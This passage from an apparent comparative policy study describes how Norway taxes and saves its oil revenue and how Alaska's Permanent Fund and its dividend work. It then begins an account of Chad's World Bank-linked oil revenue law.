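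The older institutions probably explain more about how Botswana spent its money, and the contract probably explains more about how much it had to spend. Neither was enough to make the government save. The same courts, elections and consultations were in place after 2001, when the government began to run down the reserves, and no law required it to stop.

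## Norway's oil taxes, state shareholdings and fund

Norway's parliament adopted a spending limit for its oil fund in 2001, around the time that Botswana began to run down its reserves. By then, the Norwegian state had been taking most of the profit from its offshore fields for a quarter of a century. It expects a net cash flow from petroleum of 686 billion kroner in 2026, up from about 664 billion in 2025, according to the Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026). That is $72 billion at about 9.5 kroner to the dollar, or nearly $13,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people.

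The Norwegian state receives oil revenue from taxes on oil companies, its direct stakes in oil fields, and dividends from Equinor, the oil company formerly called Statoil.

### A tax that shares the costs

Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary company tax of 22%, then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains. On 100 kroner of profit, a company pays 22 kroner in ordinary tax and 56 in special tax, or 78 in total. Norway no longer charges a royalty.

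The treatment of costs matters as much as the rate. Norskpetroleum, the government's petroleum information site, sets out the rules in *The petroleum tax system*. A company that spends 100 kroner on a platform deducts all of it from its special tax base at once, which saves 71.8 kroner. It also deducts the 100 kroner from its ordinary tax base in equal parts over six years, which saves another 22. But ordinary tax is deductible from the special tax base, so paying less of it raises the special tax by 15.8 kroner, leaving a net saving of 78.

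The company therefore pays 22% of the investment and keeps 22% of the income. If the platform brings in 120 kroner, the company has spent 22 and receives 26.4, a gain of 20%. This is the same return as without any tax, or slightly less in practice because part of the deduction arrives late. A project that is worth doing before tax is therefore still worth doing after it, which an equally heavy royalty would not guarantee. If a company has no income to deduct its costs from, the state refunds the special tax value of its losses the following year, so a newcomer drilling its first well gets nearly the same help as Equinor.

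As in Guyana, a company may deduct the cost of a new field from the income of an older one. Each krone of new spending initially costs the Norwegian treasury 78 øre, compared with 50 cents per dollar for Guyana. Norway can wait for the money more easily, and its officials know more about the projects than Guyana's do.

The companies often sell oil to their own affiliates, which tempts them to underprice it, a problem Botswana also faces with De Beers. Norway therefore taxes the companies as if they had sold the oil at a "norm price", whatever the invoice says. A Petroleum Price Council sets this price for each type of oil after collecting information from the companies and meeting them. This works because crude oil trades on an open market, which provides prices for comparison. For gas, the tax office uses actual sales prices.

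Parliament has not always kept the state's share of costs in line with its share of income. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, it let companies deduct 124% of new investment from the special tax, then levied at 56%. With the ordinary deduction included, the state bore about 91 kroner of every 100 invested but still took only 78 of every 100 earned. Leaving aside delays, a project that returned 80 kroner on 100 could be profitable for its owners even though the country lost money on it. Parliament wanted to keep shipyards and suppliers busy, and the terms covered any development plan submitted before the end of 2022. Companies hurried to meet the deadline. The Ministry of Energy now expects investment to decline as the large projects finish, with few new ones to replace them.

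### Stakes in the fields and in Equinor

The state's direct share, officially the State's Direct Financial Interest (SDFI), is ordinary ownership of part of a licence. The government sets the percentage when it awards the licence, and it varies from field to field. The state pays that percentage of the investment and running costs and receives the same percentage of the income. If a well is dry, the state loses what it spent, like the other owners. At the end of 2024 it held stakes in 183 licences and 44 producing fields, according to Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues*.

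Petoro, a state company that manages these stakes but operates no fields, had 35.3 billion kroner to invest on the state's behalf in 2025. Net cash flow that year, after such costs, was 243 billion kroner. Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b* reports that Petoro values the portfolio at 1.41 trillion kroner. Mjelde's (2026) *Statens oljeformue verdsatt til 1409 milliarder kroner* reports that the portfolio should produce about a million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2026, roughly a quarter of the country's production, but that both output and cash flow should start to fall after the next few years.

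The state also owns 67% of Equinor and receives dividends like any other shareholder. The dividends are the smallest of the main sources of income, estimated in October 2025 at about 26 billion kroner for 2026. They are arguably also the riskiest, since Equinor invests abroad. The company lost more than $20 billion in the United States between 2007 and 2019, much of it on shale.

Taxes are the largest source of the state's oil revenue. In May 2026 the official estimate for the year was 386 billion kroner, about a third more than the 292 billion expected seven months earlier. If the forecasts for dividends and fees still hold, the state's direct share should bring in another 260 to 275 billion. The Norwegian Tax Administration's *Instalment Tax 2026* gives a higher figure, 417 billion, but that is the tax on income earned in 2026, and companies pay part of it in 2027.

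To see how the sources combine, suppose a field sells 100 kroner of oil and spends 30 on running costs and new equipment, as in the Debswana example. The state owns 20% directly, Equinor owns 40% and a private company owns 40%. For simplicity, investment equals depreciation that year, and Equinor pays out all its profit.

| Out of a surplus of 70 kroner | State | Private owners |
|---|---|---|
| Direct share, 20% of the surplus | 14.0 | |
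| 78% tax on the other two owners | 43.7 | |
| Equinor's profit after tax, split 67 to 33 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Private company's profit after tax | | 6.2 |
| Total | 61.8 | 8.2 |
| Share of the surplus | 88% | 12% |

Without any shares, the state would have collected 78% in tax. Its direct ownership of a fifth of the field brought in 14 kroner, but it would have collected 11 of those in tax anyway, so ownership added only about 3. The 243 billion kroner from the direct share makes ownership look more lucrative than it is. If private companies had held the same stakes, the state would have received about 190 billion of it in tax and would not have had to provide the capital.

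The better argument for the direct share is that it makes the state a partner in the venture. Each licence is a joint venture whose partners approve the operator's budgets. Petoro is one of those partners, so it sees the costs before the tax office does.

### From 10% to 78%

In 1958 the Geological Survey of Norway advised the foreign ministry that it could rule out finding oil along the coast. In 1965 the government awarded its first 22 production licences on terms that reflected these low expectations. Companies owed a 10% royalty and ordinary company tax, and the state took no stake. They drilled about thirty disappointing wells before the American company Phillips found Ekofisk, one of the world's largest offshore fields, in late 1969.

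Parliament's industry committee responded in June 1971 with ten principles, which Norwegians call the ten oil commandments. They called for national control of all activity on the continental shelf, a state oil company, a new domestic industry built on petroleum and, as a general rule, landing the oil in Norway. They prohibited burning off usable gas except in short tests. They did not set a tax rate or establish a fund. They mainly committed all the parties to a direction before most of the money arrived.

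In 1972 parliament voted unanimously to create Statoil, wholly owned by the state. From 1973 Statoil received at least half of every new licence, and its private partners paid its share of exploration costs until they found something. In 1975, after the price of oil had quadrupled, parliament added a special tax of 25% to the company tax of 50.8%, and applied it to fields already producing, including Ekofisk. In 1980, after prices jumped again, parliament raised the special tax to 35%, for a total of almost 86%.

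By then some politicians had begun to worry about Statoil. Its share of the big Statfjord field alone was expected to bring in more money than a state company could sensibly spend, and a company that rich could have become more powerful than the ministry meant to supervise it. On 1 January 1985 the state split Statoil's licence stakes in two. Statoil kept one part, and the other became the state's direct share, whose income went straight to the treasury. Statoil managed the direct share until 2001, when the government sold some of the company's shares on the stock exchange and set up Petoro to take over.

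The worry about spending was justified. In 1987 Statoil revealed that the expansion of its Mongstad refinery would cost billions of kroner more than planned. The company's chief executive and board lost their jobs.

### Why the companies stayed

The 1975 tax was a clear case of the obsolescing bargain. Phillips had already invested in Ekofisk under one set of terms, and Norway changed them four years after production began. The companies protested, but they stayed and bid for more licences.

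Part of the reason is that a company could still earn more per barrel than before, even though the state took most of the gain from the higher price. If a barrel cost $1.50 to produce, the company kept about 59 cents at a price of $3, after the 10% royalty and the old company tax. At $12, it kept about $2.25 after the royalty and the new combined rate of 75.8%. (The cost is illustrative, and real costs in the North Sea were rising.) Extra deductions for investment also protected the company's normal return.

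Oil companies' alternatives to Norway had also got worse, because Libya, Iraq, Kuwait and Venezuela all nationalised foreign oil companies in the 1970s. Norway had courts that could rule against the government, belonged to NATO and was close to European buyers. It also awarded licences by negotiation more often than by auction, which gave companies that wanted more licences a reason not to fight the government too hard over the ones they already had.

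After the oil price crashed in 1986, Norway cut the special tax to 30% and dropped the royalty for new fields. In 1992 it settled on a combined rate of 78%, which it has kept since while shifting the balance between the two taxes. A company could reasonably expect the state to take most of a windfall and lower its demands in a slump. This gave companies some of the assurance of a stabilisation clause without limiting parliament's power to change the taxes.

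Between 2010 and 2012, several foreign pension and infrastructure funds bought stakes in Gassled, the company that owns Norway's gas pipelines. In 2013 the government cut tariffs for new contracts by up to 90%, arguing that profit should be made in the fields rather than the pipelines. Four of the owners sued and lost in the Supreme Court in 2018.

### Ministry, directorate and company

In 1972 parliament also founded the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, now the Norwegian Offshore Directorate. The ministry made policy and awarded licences, the directorate collected geological data and checked how companies ran the fields, and Statoil looked for oil and sold it. Farouk Al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist, helped design the arrangement. Norway's government had hired him in 1968, when it had only a handful of officials working on oil. In Iraq he had seen how much foreign companies knew that the Iraqi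 government did not.

The model is meant to keep any organisation from overseeing itself. A state company that also regulates can hide its cost overruns and give itself the best blocks. A ministry that runs an oil company may put the company's interests ahead of the taxpayer's. Norway later spent foreign aid on teaching the model to other producers.

Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller compared ten oil-producing countries in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011) to test whether Norway's separation of roles among three bodies works elsewhere. They concluded that separation isn't a prerequisite for a productive oil sector. It had worked where a country had both capable institutions and real political competition. Angola and Malaysia had done reasonably well with a national company that both regulated and took part in the business, while Nigeria had tried to separate the roles with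 little success. If a country has only a few dozen qualified people, dividing them among three bodies may leave none able to do its job. For such countries, the study recommended keeping the functions together until more capacity exists.

This is a serious objection to copying how Norway organised its oil sector, but the study measured how well countries developed their oil, not what happened to the money. Angola's Sonangol attracted investment and raised production. It also spent so much state revenue outside the budget that in 2011 the IMF reported a $32 billion gap in the government's accounts for 2007 to 2010, most of which it later traced to Sonangol. A combined agency may produce oil faster but make it harder for the public to hold officials accountable for the proceeds. Botswana placed a few well-positioned officials on a company board, which required less of the civil service than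 Norway's approach did.

### The fund

An official committee proposed an oil fund in 1983. Parliament created one by law in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund is now called the Government Pension Fund Global, but it has no pensioners of its own. It also makes no direct payments to individuals, unlike Alaska's fund, which pays a yearly dividend.

All of the state's net petroleum income goes into the fund. Money comes out only when parliament votes to transfer it to cover the gap between the government's spending and its other income. This prevents the common trick of paying oil money into a savings fund while borrowing the same amount elsewhere. In the budget proposed for 2026, the state expected to put in 521 billion kroner and take out 452 billion, so parliament could see that it was saving only 69 billion of new oil money.

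The fund invests only abroad. As in Botswana, this protects other exporters, and it also prevents politicians from using the fund to favour local companies. Norges Bank Investment Management, the central bank's investment arm, runs the fund under a mandate from the finance ministry. In mid-2026 about 72% of the fund was in shares and 26% in bonds, according to the manager's *The investments*. The manager publishes every holding and how it votes its shares, whereas Botswana's Pula Fund did not name its outside managers.

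The fiscal rule of 2001 is a guideline that the government should, over time, spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the capital lasts. The guideline was 4% of the fund's value until the budget for 2018, when the finance ministry lowered its estimate of the return to 3%. At 3%, the 664 billion kroner earned in 2025 lets the government spend only about 20 billion every year from then on. The energy minister also used the 20 billion figure, according to energy-pedia's *Norway reports high production and large revenues from the petroleum industry* (2025).

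The rule is a political agreement that no constitution or court enforces. Governments of the left and right have respected it for 25 years, with room to exceed it in a bad year, as they did in the pandemic of 2020. The fund has also worked as intended in slumps. In 2016, after the oil price had collapsed, the government took out more than it put in for the first time and avoided sudden cuts to services.

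### Living on the stock market

The fund held 22,014 billion kroner, about $2.3 trillion, on 30 September 2026, as NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) reported. This amounts to nearly 4 million kroner for each Norwegian. Most of the fund's recent growth has come from financial markets. In the first half of 2026, its investments earned 1,753 billion kroner, while new deposits added 89 billion.

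In October the government put its withdrawal for 2026 at 583.4 billion kroner, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026). This figure exceeds the actual transfer of 452 billion kroner in the original budget because it adjusts for the state of the economy and for one-off items. In May, the Ministry of Finance's *The Revised National Budget* (2026) estimated the withdrawal at 2.7% of the fund, below the 3% guide.

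The amount Norway spends from the fund is more of a concern as a share of the budget. Fund money paid for 21.5% of government spending in 2024 and 26.8% in the proposed budget for 2026, according to the Ministry of Finance's *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. Over the same two years it rose from 10.2% to 13.1% of the mainland economy, which excludes oil and shipping. The fund has more than doubled since 2020, so the same percentage of it is now more than twice as much money. The spending includes 85 billion kroner a year in support for Ukraine.

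The ministry warns that the budget is now more exposed to a sudden and lasting fall in the fund. It estimates that the government has to spend about 2.7% of the fund in normal years to average 3% over time, because it will need to spend more in bad years. This year's withdrawal is already about 2.7%, which leaves no spare room. If the fund lost 30% of its value, the same withdrawal would equal 3.8% of what was left, and returning to 3% would mean cutting it by about 120 billion kroner, more than 5% of the budget. The rule lets the government spread such a cut over several years, but doesn't guarantee that enough parties would vote for it.

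Parliament usually presses the government to withdraw more. The minority Labour government proposed withdrawing 608.4 billion kroner for 2027, again 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). It needed the votes of four other parties, and the November budget agreement added another 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

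The economist Martin Bech Holte made a broader argument in his 2025 bestseller, *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The country that became too rich"), that easy money had made the state careless about what its projects cost and had weakened the incentive to work and reform. Other economists disputed his figures, and slow productivity growth is common in rich countries without oil. But his argument is close to the old one about rentier states. Although Norwegians still pay high taxes, a government that covers a quarter of its spending from a fund has less need to justify each extra krone it spends.

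### Who decides what the fund may own

Since 2004 the fund has followed ethical rules that bar it from investing in companies that make certain weapons, produce tobacco or take part in serious human rights abuses. An independent Council on Ethics investigates companies and recommends exclusions, and Norges Bank decides. For twenty years the rules caused occasional diplomatic complaints and little trouble at home.

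In August 2025, a month before an election, the newspaper *Aftenposten* reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that serviced engines for fighter jets used in Gaza. The fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies, and Norges Bank then excluded five Israeli banks and the American machinery maker Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian property. The US State Department objected. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg feared that the same reasoning could force the fund to sell its shares in the big American technology companies, which sell services to Israel and make up a large part of its portfolio. In November parliament suspended new exclusions, and the government appointed a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, to review the rules.

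The committee reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed letting the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, and letting financial considerations override ethical ones in some cases (Tveitdal, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026). It also wanted Norges Bank to take more responsibility for following up with companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (News in English, 2026) called the reaction "swift and furious". Amnesty International said the changes would weaken independent scrutiny and reduce transparency (Amnesty France, *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain*). Parliament has not yet decided on the proposals.

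The Hoover Institution, in an essay on an American proposal for a public fund of AI shares, cites these disputes as evidence that even the best-run fund remains open to political pressure. That is true, but some of the pressure is legitimate, because the money belongs to the public and an elected parliament should openly debate what it may finance. The timing is more worrying. Parliament suspended the rules when they threatened to become expensive, which suggests that such commitments are weakest when they are most needed. The dispute has so far not affected the spending rule.

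### A rich democracy before the oil

The obvious objection to learning from Norway is that it would have managed its oil well under almost any contract. When Phillips struck oil, Norway already had a parliament dating from 1814, an honest civil service and a prosperous economy. It had also made this kind of bargain before. Early in the twentieth century, foreign investors wanted its waterfalls for hydroelectric power, and parliament made many private owners hand over their dams and power stations to the state, free of charge, after several decades.

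Statistical evidence supports this. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found that resource wealth went with slower growth mainly in countries with weak institutions. Thurber and colleagues similarly found that separating roles worked well only where the state was already capable.

Yet Britain was also a rich democracy drilling in the same sea. It had already stopped charging royalties on new fields when it abolished its special petroleum tax for those approved after March 1993. For some years around 2000, profits from a new field were therefore taxed at 30% in Britain and 78% in Norway. Britain also sold its state oil company in the 1980s and never set up a national oil fund. It made sense for Britain to save less, because it had over ten times as many people to share the money among and much less reason to fear that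 oil would swamp the rest of its economy. Those differences do less to justify the gap in tax rates.

Norway's own history is better evidence, because its institutions were the same throughout. In the 1970s the government borrowed heavily abroad against oil it had not yet pumped, and used the money to support wages and struggling industries. When the oil price fell in 1986, it had no fund to draw on. The government lost a confidence vote that May, its successor devalued the krone within days, and the slump that followed helped to bring on a banking crisis. Norway saved very little of its oil money until it had a law that put all of the income into one fund and, from 2001, a number that everyone could check the budget against. High oil prices after 2000 and the memory of 1986 also made saving easier.

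## Alaska's Permanent Fund and its yearly dividend

Alaska, like Norway, failed to save its first oil money. In 1969, a year after the discovery of the Prudhoe Bay field, the state sold drilling leases for $900 million, more than its annual budget, and legislators spent the money within a few years. In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through a new pipeline, voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund was worth $91 billion in mid-2026 (Schena 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*) and pays for a yearly cheque to nearly every resident.

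### What the constitution protects

The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income into the fund. A later law raised the minimum to 50% for leases issued after 1979, as the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource* explains. These deposits become principal, which the state may invest but cannot spend without another constitutional amendment.

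The rule leaves out oil taxes, so it covers less of the oil money than it seems to. The old Prudhoe Bay leases carry a royalty of one eighth. On oil worth $100 at the field, the state receives $12.50 in royalty and must save about $3.13. It may spend the other $9.37 and everything it collects in oil taxes. Norway, by contrast, puts all its net oil income into its fund.

Investment income goes into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The Alaska Legislature's *UGF Short Fiscal Summary* (2026) projected that this account would hold about $12 billion, roughly an eighth of the fund, at the end of June 2026.

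The constitution also protects only the principal's dollar amount, and inflation reduces what that money can buy. Legislators are supposed to move some earnings into the principal each year to make up for this, but they can choose not to. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026), an AI-written article on a local site, reported that they had not done so for two years in a row.

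### How the state calculates the dividend

The first dividend law, passed in 1980, would have paid residents $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 because it treated newcomers unequally. Legislators switched to equal payments, and Alaskans received their first payments, $1,000 each, that year. Adults and children qualify after a full year's residence, as do foreign citizens who live there permanently.

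The formula, which is still in state law, adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total and gives half of that to residents. If the fund earned $4 billion every year, the five-year total would be $20 billion and the dividends would total $2.1 billion, or $3,500 each for 600,000 people. The formula therefore pays out slightly more than half of an average year's income. The size of the dividend depends mainly on financial markets, since new oil money is now tiny compared with the fund.

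### Voters as shareholders

Jay Hammond, the Republican governor who promoted the fund, hoped that a dividend would give Alaskans a personal reason to protect it. *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026), a working paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, develops this argument. A politician who wants to spend the fund's money on a new programme has to explain why the programme is worth more to each voter than the cheque. Botswana's government, by contrast, paid no dividend, so no household's payment shrank as it ran down its savings for two decades.

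The survival of the principal is weak evidence for this, because the constitution would have protected it anyway. The earnings reserve is a better test, since a simple majority of legislators could have spent all of it in any year. Under the system that lasted until 2018, the fund paid out about $25 billion, of which $24.4 billion went to dividends. Legislators also moved $8.3 billion more into the principal than they had to, so later legislatures could not spend it. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the earnings for state services. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, legislators spent more than $10 billion from other reserves, which paid no dividends, before they spent any of the fund's earnings.

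### The veto of 2016 and the court's ruling

By 2016 those other reserves were running low and the state had a deficit of several billion dollars. The legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker, an independent, used his veto to cut this to $695.65 million. The legislature did not override him, and each Alaskan received $1,022, about half what they had expected.

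One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the dividend law transferred the money automatically and left the governor nothing to veto. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court based its decision on an older part of the constitution that forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The constitution's framers had wanted legislators to weigh every use of public money against the others each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties going into the fund. The plaintiffs argued that the exception also covered income from the fund, because the amendment sends that income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

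The court disagreed. It found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had meant to exempt the income, and held that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". A formula in ordinary law therefore doesn't oblige the legislature to pay, even after more than thirty years of payments.

The fund's founders barred later politicians from spending the savings but let them decide how to use the income. A 1976 legislative report said the wording was meant to give future legislatures "the maximum flexibility" in using the earnings, and listed a dividend as one possibility. The history in the ruling doesn't support Kaznacheev's argument that politicians later brought discretion back into a system designed to exclude it.

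### Two laws for the same money

In 2018 the legislature began to use the fund's earnings for public services as well as dividends, under a new law that lets it withdraw up to 5% of the fund's five-year average value each year. For the 2027 budget year, which began in July 2026, that average was $79.9 billion, allowing a withdrawal of $4 billion. These withdrawals now provide more than 66% of the state's general revenue, so schools, police and dividends all depend on the same money.

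The 2018 law limits the total withdrawal but doesn't set the share that goes to dividends, and legislators left the old dividend formula in place. Under that formula, dividends for the 2027 budget year would have been about $2.37 billion, or 59% of the withdrawal. Legislators have paid much less than the formula provides. The 2025 dividends cost $685 million, about 18% of that year's withdrawal.

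| Year of payment | Dividend under the formula | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | about $2,000 | $1,022 |
| 2025 | $3,892 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $3,650 | $1,000, plus $200 in energy relief |

The Alaska Governor's Office estimated the formula amounts for 2025 and 2026 in its *FY26 Governor's Proposed Budget* (2024) and *FY 2027 Budget at a Glance*. According to Kaznacheev, the 2025 payment is the lowest in the programme's history when adjusted for inflation, lower even than the $331 paid in 1984.

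The 5% limit is also an ordinary law. If legislators can ignore the dividend formula, they can probably exceed the limit too, provided the earnings reserve holds enough money. The fund's trustees want a constitutional amendment that would merge the two accounts and cap withdrawals permanently.

### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

Governor Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won office in 2018 on a promise of full dividends, but the legislature never approved one that followed the formula. The 2025 budget shows why. Radio Kenai's *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD* reported a projected surplus of $57 million. An extra $100 per person would have cost about $68 million, leaving a deficit.

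In December 2025 Dunleavy again proposed the full amount, which would have required $1.5 billion from the Constitutional Budget Reserve, a separate savings account, according to KTOO's *Dunleavy’s proposed budget requires $1.5B from savings* (2025). That was almost half the reserve's balance. The following April, a budget with a dividend of about $3,800 reached the state House floor. Three Republicans joined the largely Democratic majority to remove the withdrawal from savings, and the House then passed a $1,500 dividend 21 to 19, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026).

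Negotiations with the Senate reduced the dividend to $1,000. The two chambers used unexpected oil revenue to add $200 for energy costs, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. Nearly 600,000 people were due payments starting in October (Newsroom America, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026).

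These fights suggest that voters defend the cheque more reliably than they defend public savings. Supporters of a large dividend repeatedly tried to pay for it from the reserve. In 2022 the state Senate approved a payment of $5,500. The two chambers then agreed on $3,850, but part of that would have come from the reserve, which required a three-quarters majority. The House fell one vote short, so that money stayed in the reserve and residents received about $3,200 (Peninsula Clarion's *After House balks at bigger figure, budget OK’d with $3,200 payout*).

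Voters remembered that Walker had cut their dividends. He abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018 and lost when he ran again in 2022. He said that year that he had thrown himself "on the permanent fund grenade", according to the Peninsula Clarion's *Walker hopes voters willing to accept hard truths*. In 2026 he proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 to each resident (Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). This would have cost about $6 billion, half of the earnings reserve, and given each resident the equivalent of ten years of dividends at the current rate. He was not among the top seven finishers in the August primary.

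But voters' anger has not restored the formula. In November they elected a Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, as governor (Stone 2026, *Alaska elects Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor*). One of the candidates he defeated, the Republican Bernadette Wilson, had promised in her official candidate statement to bring back the full dividend (Wilson 2026). Voters choose a governor for many reasons, so her defeat is weak evidence of their views on the dividend. Still, politicians can now shrink the dividend only at some risk to their careers, and nobody has yet managed to abolish it.

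### Do people work less?

The dividend's effect on employment is hard to measure because almost every Alaskan receives it, which leaves no one in the state to compare them with. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) instead compared Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They chose an average that matched Alaska's employment rate from 1977 to 1981 and roughly matched its mix of ages, education and industries.

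The share of Alaskans with a job was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state, practically no difference. To judge how large a gap could arise by chance, the economists repeated the comparison 1,836 times, pretending that other states had introduced a dividend or that it had begun in other years. About 94% of these trials produced a larger gap than the real one. Alaska had also abolished its income tax in 1980, which could have encouraged work and hidden a harmful effect of the dividend on employment, but the economists found no sign of this in a separate test.

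Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 10% of the adult population. This result is less certain. The estimated increase shrank to 1.1 points and lost statistical significance when the economists used the same mix of states for both measures, and it nearly vanished when they compared Alaska with Washington alone.

The economists think this is because people spend their dividends locally, which creates jobs and offsets any tendency to work less. Studies of lottery winners suggest that payments of this size would lower employment by 1.7 percentage points, and research on government spending suggests that the extra demand would raise it by 1 point. The net fall of 0.7 points is consistent with the study's results, which have a margin of error running from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3. The results do make a large fall unlikely, at least for a payment that averaged about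 $3,900 a year per household.

### Poverty and children

The dividend has a clearer effect on poverty. The economists Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that it lifted about 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line in 2015, reducing poverty by about a third (Saport, 2017, *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska*). The 2015 payment was unusually large. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024), which covers the years since 1990, estimates the reduction at 20% to 40%.

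Berman used census records of individual households to estimate how many people would have been poor without the dividend. He corrected for official figures missing much of the dividend income paid to children. In rural Indigenous communities, the dividend lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. Without it, up to 15% of Alaska's children would have been poor in most years, instead of 10%. Inequality hardly changed, because rich residents receive the same cheque. The effect on poverty has weakened since 2000 as inflation has reduced the dividend's value.

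These estimates cover only the direct effect of the cash and leave out what the state might have done for poor families with the same money. Other research suggests that the cash itself helps children. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023) linked dividend records to reports of child abuse and neglect. An extra $1,000 in the first months of a child's life made a referral to child protection by age three about 10% less likely, a drop of 2 percentage points.

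### What Alaska may have given up

On a less favourable view, the dividend protected the fund at the expense of public services and a normal tax system. The full dividend proposed for 2026 would have cost half of the roughly $4.8 billion it takes to run all the state's agencies. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, and the legislature didn't pass the income tax that Walker proposed as governor. Kaznacheev counts low taxes as one of the model's achievements, but they leave Alaska close to a rentier state, whose voters may watch their dividend more closely than the rest of the budget.

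The dividend can't have caused Alaska to abolish its income tax, because legislators did so two years before anyone received a payment. It may have made the tax harder to bring back, since the state would be taxing wages while sending cheques to everyone. There is little evidence on how the dividend affected public services. Jones and Marinescu found a possible fall in education's share of state spending after 1982, but no significant change for health or welfare. They warn that their comparison states matched Alaska poorly on spending.

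Keithley (2026) argues in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that cutting the dividend to pay for services burdens the poor most. In 2026 a family of four received $9,800 less than under the formula, which is about 20% of income for a family earning $50,000 and 2% for one earning $500,000. An income tax could raise the same money while taking more from the richer family. It would also reach the many seasonal workers who live in other states and lose nothing when the dividend falls.

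In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed a compromise: a 4% summer sales tax and a constitutionally guaranteed dividend that would be smaller than the formula's but larger than recent ones (Juneau Empire, 2026). Residents would receive half of each year's withdrawal from the fund. Neil Steininger, a former state budget director, objected that this would give the state's steadiest income to the dividend and leave public services more dependent on the price of oil (Alaska Public Media, *Would Gov. Dunleavy’s fiscal plan solve Alaska’s long-running budget issues*, 2026).

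## Chad's oil revenue law and the World Bank

Chadians had little power over their president, Idriss Déby, whereas Alaskans can vote against a governor who cuts their dividend. Déby had seized the presidency in 1990 and was still in office when oil companies prepared to develop the country's southern fields. The World Bank, which lends to the governments of poorer countries, tried to restrain him by backing the project on condition that Chad pass a law on how to spend the oil money. Chad passed the law in 1999 but rewrote it in 2006, little more than two years after the oil began to flow.

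### A small loan that made the project possible

Companies had known about Chad's oil since around 1970, but civil war and low prices kept them from producing it. Chad is also landlocked, so the oil needed a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon to the Atlantic. The pipeline and the first three fields would cost an estimated $3.7 billion. ExxonMobil led the consortium that planned the project, with Chevron and Malaysia's state oil company, Petronas, as its partners.

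The companies and their banks would not go ahead without an international development lender, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), the Bank's review of its own work. The Bank and its private-sector arm put up about $340 million for the two countries, only 9% of the estimated cost. The companies valued the Bank's presence more than its money because it in effect insured them against the obsolescing bargain. As *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* explains, a government should hesitate to break its contract with investors if it could lose future loans from the Bank by doing so.

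The Bank used the same position to bargain with Chad, one of the poorest countries in the world, where output per person was about a dollar a day. Gould and Winters write in *Petroleum blues* that the Bank hoped to make the country a model. Local campaigners wanted to delay the oil project until the state could manage the money. The Bank approved the project in 2000 and tried to train officials while the companies built the pipeline.

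### How the law divided the oil money

The companies paid Chad's royalties and dividends into a Citibank account in London, and loan repayments to the Bank came out of that account first. The Government of Chad's *Loi n°002/PR/06* (2006), which amended the 1999 law, prints the original terms beside the new ones. Under the original terms, $10 of every $100 in royalties went into a savings fund for future generations. The government had to spend $72 on priority sectors: health and social affairs, education, infrastructure, rural development, and the environment and water. Another $4.50 went to the oil-producing region, and $13.50 went to the general budget.

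A nine-member oversight board, the Collège, had to approve the spending of the earmarked money. Its members were a supreme court judge, two members of parliament, the head of the treasury, the national director of the regional central bank and four representatives of civil society. The board had no power to punish a ministry that ignored it.

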